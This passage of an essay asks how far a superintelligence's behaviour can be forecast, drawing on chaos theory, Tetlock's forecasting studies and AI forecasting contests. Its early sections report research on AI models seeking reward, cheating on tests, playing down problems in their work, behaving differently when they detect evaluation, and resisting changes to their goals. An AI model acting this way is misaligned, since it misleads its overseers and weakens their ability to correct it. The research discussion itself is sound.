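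This is good evidence that the behaviour Cotra described can arise, and Cotra described it before anyone had measured it. But it may depend heavily on the details of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably had far less of this training than o3, which would fit the theory, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

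Reward-seeking also complicates the track hypothesis. Even if the makers all shared one value, the superintelligence might pursue a different end state, in which it has taken control of whatever produces its reward. Højmark and colleagues mention this as the extreme case. Nobody would list that state among the things people value, but a forecaster who studied the training as well as the makers' aims could add it.

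### Consistent or erratic errors

Forecasting from an agent's goal works only if the agent pursues the same goal each time. It is easy to correct for a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy, but not for one whose readings vary at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same tasks repeatedly and split their errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which differs between attempts. They called a model incoherent to the extent that its errors came from variance.

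Errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more consistent in some experiments, mostly on easier tasks, and less consistent in several others. Hägele's team concluded that highly capable AIs working on hard problems may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The finding comes from tests on models from 2025, however, and agents now complete much longer tasks. A superintelligence that beats the best human experts at designing drugs or running companies must also be able to follow long plans through, so it cannot be erratic in everything. But the finding still casts doubt on whether its remaining failures would all point in one direction.

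Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a trend in the opposite direction. It notes that current models often try to score well in ways their makers did not intend, such as writing code that passes only the specific tests they expect or playing down problems in their work. It argues that this misbehaviour is "still somewhat incoherent" but looks increasingly as if it came from a single motive, to do well in training and evaluations. This is a judgement based on many examples, not a measurement. It is compatible with Hägele's results, because a model can have one motive and still pursue it clumsily.

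A model can also behave consistently within one kind of situation and differently in another, as Hacker Opus did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, proposed a rule for which behaviours carry over from training to ordinary use. "Reflexes", which are quick habits that need no reasoning, such as a clickbait style of writing, carry over, but plans that a model works out over many steps to reach a goal, such as breaking into a website to raise its score, do not. The rule is based on everyday use of two models that were known for cheating on benchmarks but never tried anything comparable in nostalgebraist's own work. If the rule holds up, people could forecast an ungraded agent's quick habits from its training better than its multi-step plans. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one type of situation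 and not in another.

It is hard to speak of a superintelligence's goal in the singular if its goals depend on the situation. A person who is ruthless at poker and kind at home is still predictable to somebody who knows which setting they are in. To predict a superintelligence this way, a forecaster would have to know which of its training situations the agent would see a new one as resembling, and many of the situations the agent creates would resemble none of them.

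### From today's models to superintelligence

These experiments are a long way from a superintelligence. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made testing existing models its second priority because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks change behaviour, hoping that these relationships will hold for later systems.

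One difficulty is that developers react to the problems they find. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase in future models as companies did more reinforcement learning. But companies also try to stop cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported a benchmark in which the security company Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios where it could cheat. Some of the newest models rarely did. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated in more than 10%. A forecast based only on the growth of reinforcement learning would have missed these large differences between companies, because it would have left out how hard each one tried to prevent cheating.

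The low figures may also mean either that the models have become more honest or that they have become better at working out when somebody is testing them. Højmark and colleagues saw the latter in some of their tests, where a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. If models do this often, their observed behaviour becomes a worse guide to what a more capable model will do when nobody is checking.

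The influence of human writing may also fade. Models first trained on human text seem to pick up recognisable human characters, good and bad, which makes some of their behaviour understandable afterwards and occasionally predictable. A superintelligence that learned mainly by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, might pick up little from human characters. If earlier AIs design a superintelligence, they may train it with methods that don't exist yet.

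The arithmetic of selection should apply to any system that learns from reward, however intelligent, but a forecaster would still have to measure what the system does at the start and what its grader actually rewards. The arithmetic also covers only behaviour during training. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to that goal. Both behave the same way while a grader has power over them, and the experiments on o3 cannot tell them apart. Once an agent is so capable that no grader can affect anything it cares about, the first kind would still try to get high scores, but the second would no longer have a reason to.

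## Is there a horizon beyond which forecasts fail?

A forecast based on an agent's training should be more accurate for the agent's first week of work than for its hundredth year, because by then the agent will have met many situations its makers never thought of. A prediction horizon is the point past which forecasts do no better than chance or a base rate (how often the thing usually happens), and it is specific to one quantity and one forecaster. Writers on superintelligence often describe the loss of accuracy as a horizon, but some of them use a single horizon for the whole future.

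For example, meteorologists can usefully forecast rain in London several days ahead. Three weeks ahead, they do about as well as someone who looks up how often it rains there at that time of year. Yet anybody can forecast that London will be warmer in July 2040 than in January 2040. A sailor who can only look at the sky cannot forecast rain as far ahead as a meteorologist with satellites.

### How fast errors grow

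In some systems, which mathematicians call chaotic, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Call the initial error E and the rate of growth λ. After a time t, the error is E × e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, D. This happens at the time T for which E × e^(λT) = D. Dividing both sides by E and taking natural logarithms gives λT = ln(D/E), so:

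T = (1/λ) × ln(D/E)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the forecaster starts with an error of 1% and gives up when it reaches 100%, D/E is 100, its logarithm is about 4.6, and T is about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would cut the initial error to 0.1% but extend the horizon by less than seven days, and each further tenfold improvement would add the same amount. Forecasting a year ahead would require an initial error of about one part in 10^55. On these figures, a one-day gain, the most that learned weather models achieved for rain, is equivalent to cutting the initial error by about 30%.

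The same formula gives a very long horizon when errors grow slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years, so an error of 15 metres today would take about 100 million years to reach the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The formula can also overestimate how far ahead we can forecast, because it assumes that errors always double at the same speed. In the atmosphere, small eddies change much faster than large storms. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that each improvement in measurement might therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added two days, halving it again added one day, and each further halving added half as much as the last, the total gain would never exceed four days.

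### How long political forecasts last

Nobody knows the value of λ for world politics, or whether it has one. Old forecasts are mostly a poor guide, because many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Some precise forecasts did well, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 3% too high.

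The psychologist Philip Tetlock made precise scoring possible by asking experts for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's largest party would keep its majority or whether its economy would grow faster. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of these forecasts had "declined toward chance five years out". The scores in his 2005 book, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, show a smaller drop than that suggests, from an already low level. Experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in what happened, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years, captured about 13%. For non-experts the figures were about 14% and 13%.

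Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) recounts that Kahneman and Klein, psychologists who described when expert intuition can be trusted, inferred from Tetlock's work that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They pointed out that the twentieth century would have taken a different and unknowable course if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been born girls.

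Tetlock also asked a few questions that took much longer to resolve. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

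The "base rate" columns below show the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave every country that probability. This score is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
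| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did well. Their 25-year forecasts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, and 9% to those that did not. Experts on borders were no more accurate than anyone else.

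Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and estimated that forecasts of border changes would become no better than answering 50% every time at just over 50 years, while the nuclear experts would still do much better than that at 100 years. But answering 50% is a poor strategy for rare events, so this is a lenient test. The border forecasters' scores were about a third better than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth better at 25. By that stricter standard, their horizon may not be much longer than 25 years.

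*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, takes up an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. A country that builds a nuclear weapon needs the technical means and a strong motive, and has to withstand foreign pressure. Borders change for many different reasons, so knowing about one case helps less with the next. The paper also measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. For nuclear experts this fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while on borders it fell from 86% to 75%.

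Tetlock's team deliberately chose quantities that change slowly, and asked people to judge about one country a minute. The sample was small, and there was only one course of history to score the forecasts against. The nuclear experts had also thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' Brier scores on that question would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The arrival of superintelligence could likewise make experts in many fields less accurate than other forecasters, all at once, if the experts expect the world to keep working as it does today.

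### Limits on any intelligence

In a 2016 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that if chaos limits human forecasters, it should limit superintelligent ones too. Nobody can simulate the world exactly, because the computation required grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks. Any predictor therefore has to simplify, and the resulting errors build up until the prediction is worthless. Beyond that point, more computing power helps little. Lawrence compared this with machine tools. Once people used machines to make better machines, precision went far beyond what anyone could achieve by hand, but it never became infinite.

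Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put a similar argument in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. How well an agent predicts depends on how accurately it applies the rule, how fast it calculates, what probabilities it starts from and what data it has. An agent can improve its accuracy and speed by rewriting its own program, but only until its calculations are perfect and run as fast as its hardware allows. It cannot improve its starting probabilities by thought alone, because a good reason to change them would have to come from data, and it has to interact with the world to get more data.

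Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads nine times out of ten, and you think these equally likely. After three heads in a row, the probability that it is weighted is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%. A superintelligence that knew only these facts would get the same answer, however long it thought. Five more heads in a row would raise the probability to 99%.

Benthall argued against an intelligence explosion. Bostrom had modelled a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort grows with intelligence while resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, but if resistance also grows in step with intelligence, the ratio approaches a constant and growth is only linear. Benthall concluded that people should worry less about self-improving machines and more about access to data, though he granted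 that his argument was not decisive.

The coin example leaves out cases where the data already contain an answer that nobody has worked out. Chess players can find better moves without new data about the rules. The proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state used facts that physicists had known for half a century. An agent that thought better than we do could presumably find many more results like this. It could also buy hardware or install sensors, and Benthall's argument doesn't show how hard that would be.

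Sotala accepted that there are real limits to prediction, but argued that humans may be nowhere near them. He cited a later tournament of Tetlock's, in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The superforecasters had ordinary human brains and mostly no special knowledge of the subjects, so the other participants must have been well short of what was possible. Sotala's preprint suggested that AI might even master fields that are now too hard for people, but the revised paper's abstract claimed only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

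Lawrence and Sotala can both be right. In a chaotic system, an agent with far better instruments and computers might be able to forecast only a week or two further ahead than we can. But an agent that competes with others only needs to forecast further ahead than they do. For example, a trader who knew share prices one day before everyone else would soon be very rich.

### Is a limited agent easier to forecast?

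Limits on an agent's foresight make some forecasts about it easier. If it cannot predict the weather or the markets a year ahead, we can rule out plans that depend on knowing either exactly. It will probably also prefer plans that work in many possible futures. Such plans tend to involve holding spare resources, gathering good information and keeping options open, and a forecaster can expect these without knowing which future will occur.

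Lawrence thought that an intelligent agent would often respond to uncertainty by holding back, as the ancient sceptic Aenesidemus recommended. He objected to Bostrom's paperclip maker, which responds to uncertainty by using more and more resources to check its count. Who is right depends on what the agent wants. An agent that cares about wasted energy will stop checking fairly soon, but one that cares only about the count has no reason to stop.

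The same limits make other forecasts harder. We expect a very capable agent to get what it wants, but we should be less confident of this if events can defeat it. Its actions are also harder to forecast because it will react to events that neither it nor we can foresee. For example, if a superintelligence steers a shipping company's vessels around storms, nobody can say today which route a ship will take next March.

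However, the ship will probably still arrive, because the company can change its course as the weather develops. Suppose the wind pushes a boat one kilometre to the left or right every hour, at random. After 100 hours, an unsteered boat will typically be about 10 kilometres off its line, and after 10,000 hours about 100 kilometres. If the crew corrects half of the deviation each hour, the boat will typically be only about one kilometre off, however long the voyage lasts. Errors that an agent keeps correcting do not grow, so the formula for chaotic systems doesn't apply to them. We can therefore forecast such an agent's destination much further ahead than its route.

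An agent cannot correct a one-time, irreversible action, such as releasing a new organism into the sea. If the agent cannot foresee the result, we have no reason to think that we can.

### A wall or a slope?

Vinge's image of a wall suggests that forecasts work up to a point and then fail. Hanson saw no such boundary and wrote that our vision just "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Tetlock's results look more like Hanson's fog, since the accuracy of forecasts about borders got worse over 25 years without a sudden drop. But nothing in those 25 years was as disruptive as superintelligence would be, so his results are weak evidence against a wall.

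Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they could not follow developments in technology and society. Other observers, such as large research organisations, might understand the whole system better than anyone had before. A sailor's horizon also depends on the observer. It is about 5 kilometres away from two metres above the water and about 25 kilometres away from the top of a 50-metre mast, and it moves back as the ship sails towards it.

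The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to the idea of such a horizon on the grounds that an unpredictable future is nothing new. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is an "ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. A reader replied that people know a good deal about both. They know roughly how fast share prices rise over the long run and that crashes are more common than a simple bell curve implies, and when they argue about the climate, they disagree by only a few degrees.

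This exchange points to a difference between Szabo's examples and Vinge's. When forecasts of rain or share prices fail, forecasters can use a base rate from decades of records. After superintelligence arrives, many of the old records may no longer apply, and there will be no new ones yet. Even if forecasters' knowledge faded gradually, they could still reach something like a wall, because they would have no base rate to use once that knowledge was gone.

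Forecasts may seem to fail beyond a horizon partly because we measure the distance in years. The researcher Martín Soto proposed measuring it instead by the number of basic operations that minds and machines carry out as they think. Suppose you can roughly forecast the next 20 years at today's pace. If the world starts to think and change ten times as fast, your horizon shrinks to two years but still covers the same amount of change.

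Soto saw several problems with this reassuring picture. Biological humans would not speed up with everything else. If change came ten times faster, someone who now spends an hour a day thinking about the future would have only six minutes for each day's worth of change at today's pace. People who became software could think faster, but if the number of thinking machines also grew, their share of the world's thinking would still shrink. A larger civilisation might also be harder to predict, even for a forecaster who kept pace, because its parts would affect one another and so could not be predicted separately. People's rules of thumb also come from a slower world and might not work in a faster one.

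Soto's measure is useful for things that depend mainly on thinking, such as new inventions. It is less useful for physical processes, since errors in a weather forecast would double just as quickly if everybody thought a million times faster.

### When the far future is easier

Bostrom thinks that the very long term may be easier to forecast than the time before it. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of him in *The New Yorker*, quotes his comparison with a traveller. You may have no idea where she will be an hour after she sets out, but be able to predict that she will have arrived after five hours. Bostrom applies this to technology: if history started again, the industrial revolution might happen elsewhere, at another time, or not at all, but he expects that after 100,000 years people would have made all the same inventions.

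Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He therefore thinks that the further ahead one looks, the less likely life is to go on much as it is now. He expects that humanity will either become something much greater or die out.

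A formula that Tetlock and colleagues used to check their forecasters' reasoning shows how a longer horizon can make forecasting easier. If an event has a probability f of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. If f is 1%, the probability is about 10% after ten years, 50% after 69 years and 99% after 500. So a forecaster can be fairly confident that the event won't happen within ten years and nearly certain that it will happen within 500, but has only an even chance of being right about whether it will happen within 69.

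In human politics, some effects may be easier to forecast over long periods than over short ones. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Treisman found this for the effect of economic development on democracy.

All this depends on the process having an end point. The traveller must have a destination and not turn back, and the yearly probability f must not fall towards zero. The size of f also matters. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of the event happening within 500 years is only 39%. Bostrom's track hypothesis also needs an end point, which is the state that best satisfies whatever value wins.

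The completion conjecture also concerns what people or their successors will be able to do, not what they will choose to do. A forecaster could be sure that somebody will one day be able to move planets and still not know whether anyone will. A superintelligence might also forbid some kinds of research, and technological development would then stop short of completion. Bostrom's forecast passes Nielsen's test because it makes the continuation of ordinary life less probable. But both of the futures he expects instead include a very wide range of possibilities, and the differences among those possibilities would matter a great deal to people.

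### Forecasters are changing too

A horizon depends on the forecaster, so it could move if machines became better at forecasting than people, and they have improved very quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2025 the professionals were ahead by 20 points a question. In a contest from May to August 2026, where 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects such as Tesla's car deliveries, the gap was 0.26 points, which is a statistical tie.

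In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In spring 2026, a bot using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130. AI systems took the top two places that September, the first time an AI had won. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test.

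Much of this skill may consist of using what other people already know. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters in the benchmark with the market prices that they could see. Of these, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it. A superintelligence would have no market price to copy when forecasting something that nobody had thought to bet on.

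The contests also ask about events a few months ahead, for which forecasters can use news reports, markets and base rates. They show that AI can match the best human forecasters on such questions, but they do not test whether it can forecast further ahead. Nobody will be able to score its 25-year forecasts until the 2050s. For a chaotic quantity, a better forecaster, however good, would extend the horizon only slightly.

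Still, better forecasters matter for Vinge's argument, which compares a superintelligence with unaided people. People might instead forecast its behaviour with AI that is nearly as capable, which would narrow the gap between forecaster and agent. They would then have to know whether to trust the forecasting AI. If the same company had trained both systems in the same way, the forecaster might share the tendencies it was meant to warn people about.

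### Is there any reason to steer?

If the strong unpredictability claim is true, all such help is useless and, as Bostrom complained, nobody has any reason to try to make the singularity go well.

Bostrom's point shows that people can't consistently hold both that the future after superintelligence is wholly unknowable and that we should prepare for it in one way rather than another. It doesn't show that the future is knowable. Most people feel sure that some ways of building a superintelligence are better than others, so they may want to reject the claim that the future is unknowable. But an unwelcome consequence is not evidence that a claim is false, just as a patient's wish for a treatment has no bearing on whether one exists.

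The argument works better as a guide to action. Suppose you think there is only a 10% chance that anyone can foresee how present choices will affect the world after superintelligence. Suppose also that, if they can, some precaution would raise the probability of a good outcome by five percentage points. In the other 90% of cases, the precaution has no foreseeable effect, so its expected benefit is half a percentage point. If you think that benefit outweighs the precaution's disadvantages, it is worth taking, even though you think the strong claim is probably true.

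The harm done by a precaution remains even if the future turns out to be unknowable. If the precaution delays a cure for a disease by a year, people will die of the disease in that year whatever happens later.

Someone certain of the strong claim couldn't use consequences to choose between designs for a superintelligence. They could still decide whether to postpone superintelligence, by comparing the present, which they know, with a future about which they know nothing. If they were fairly happy with the present, they might reasonably want to postpone it for as long as possible.
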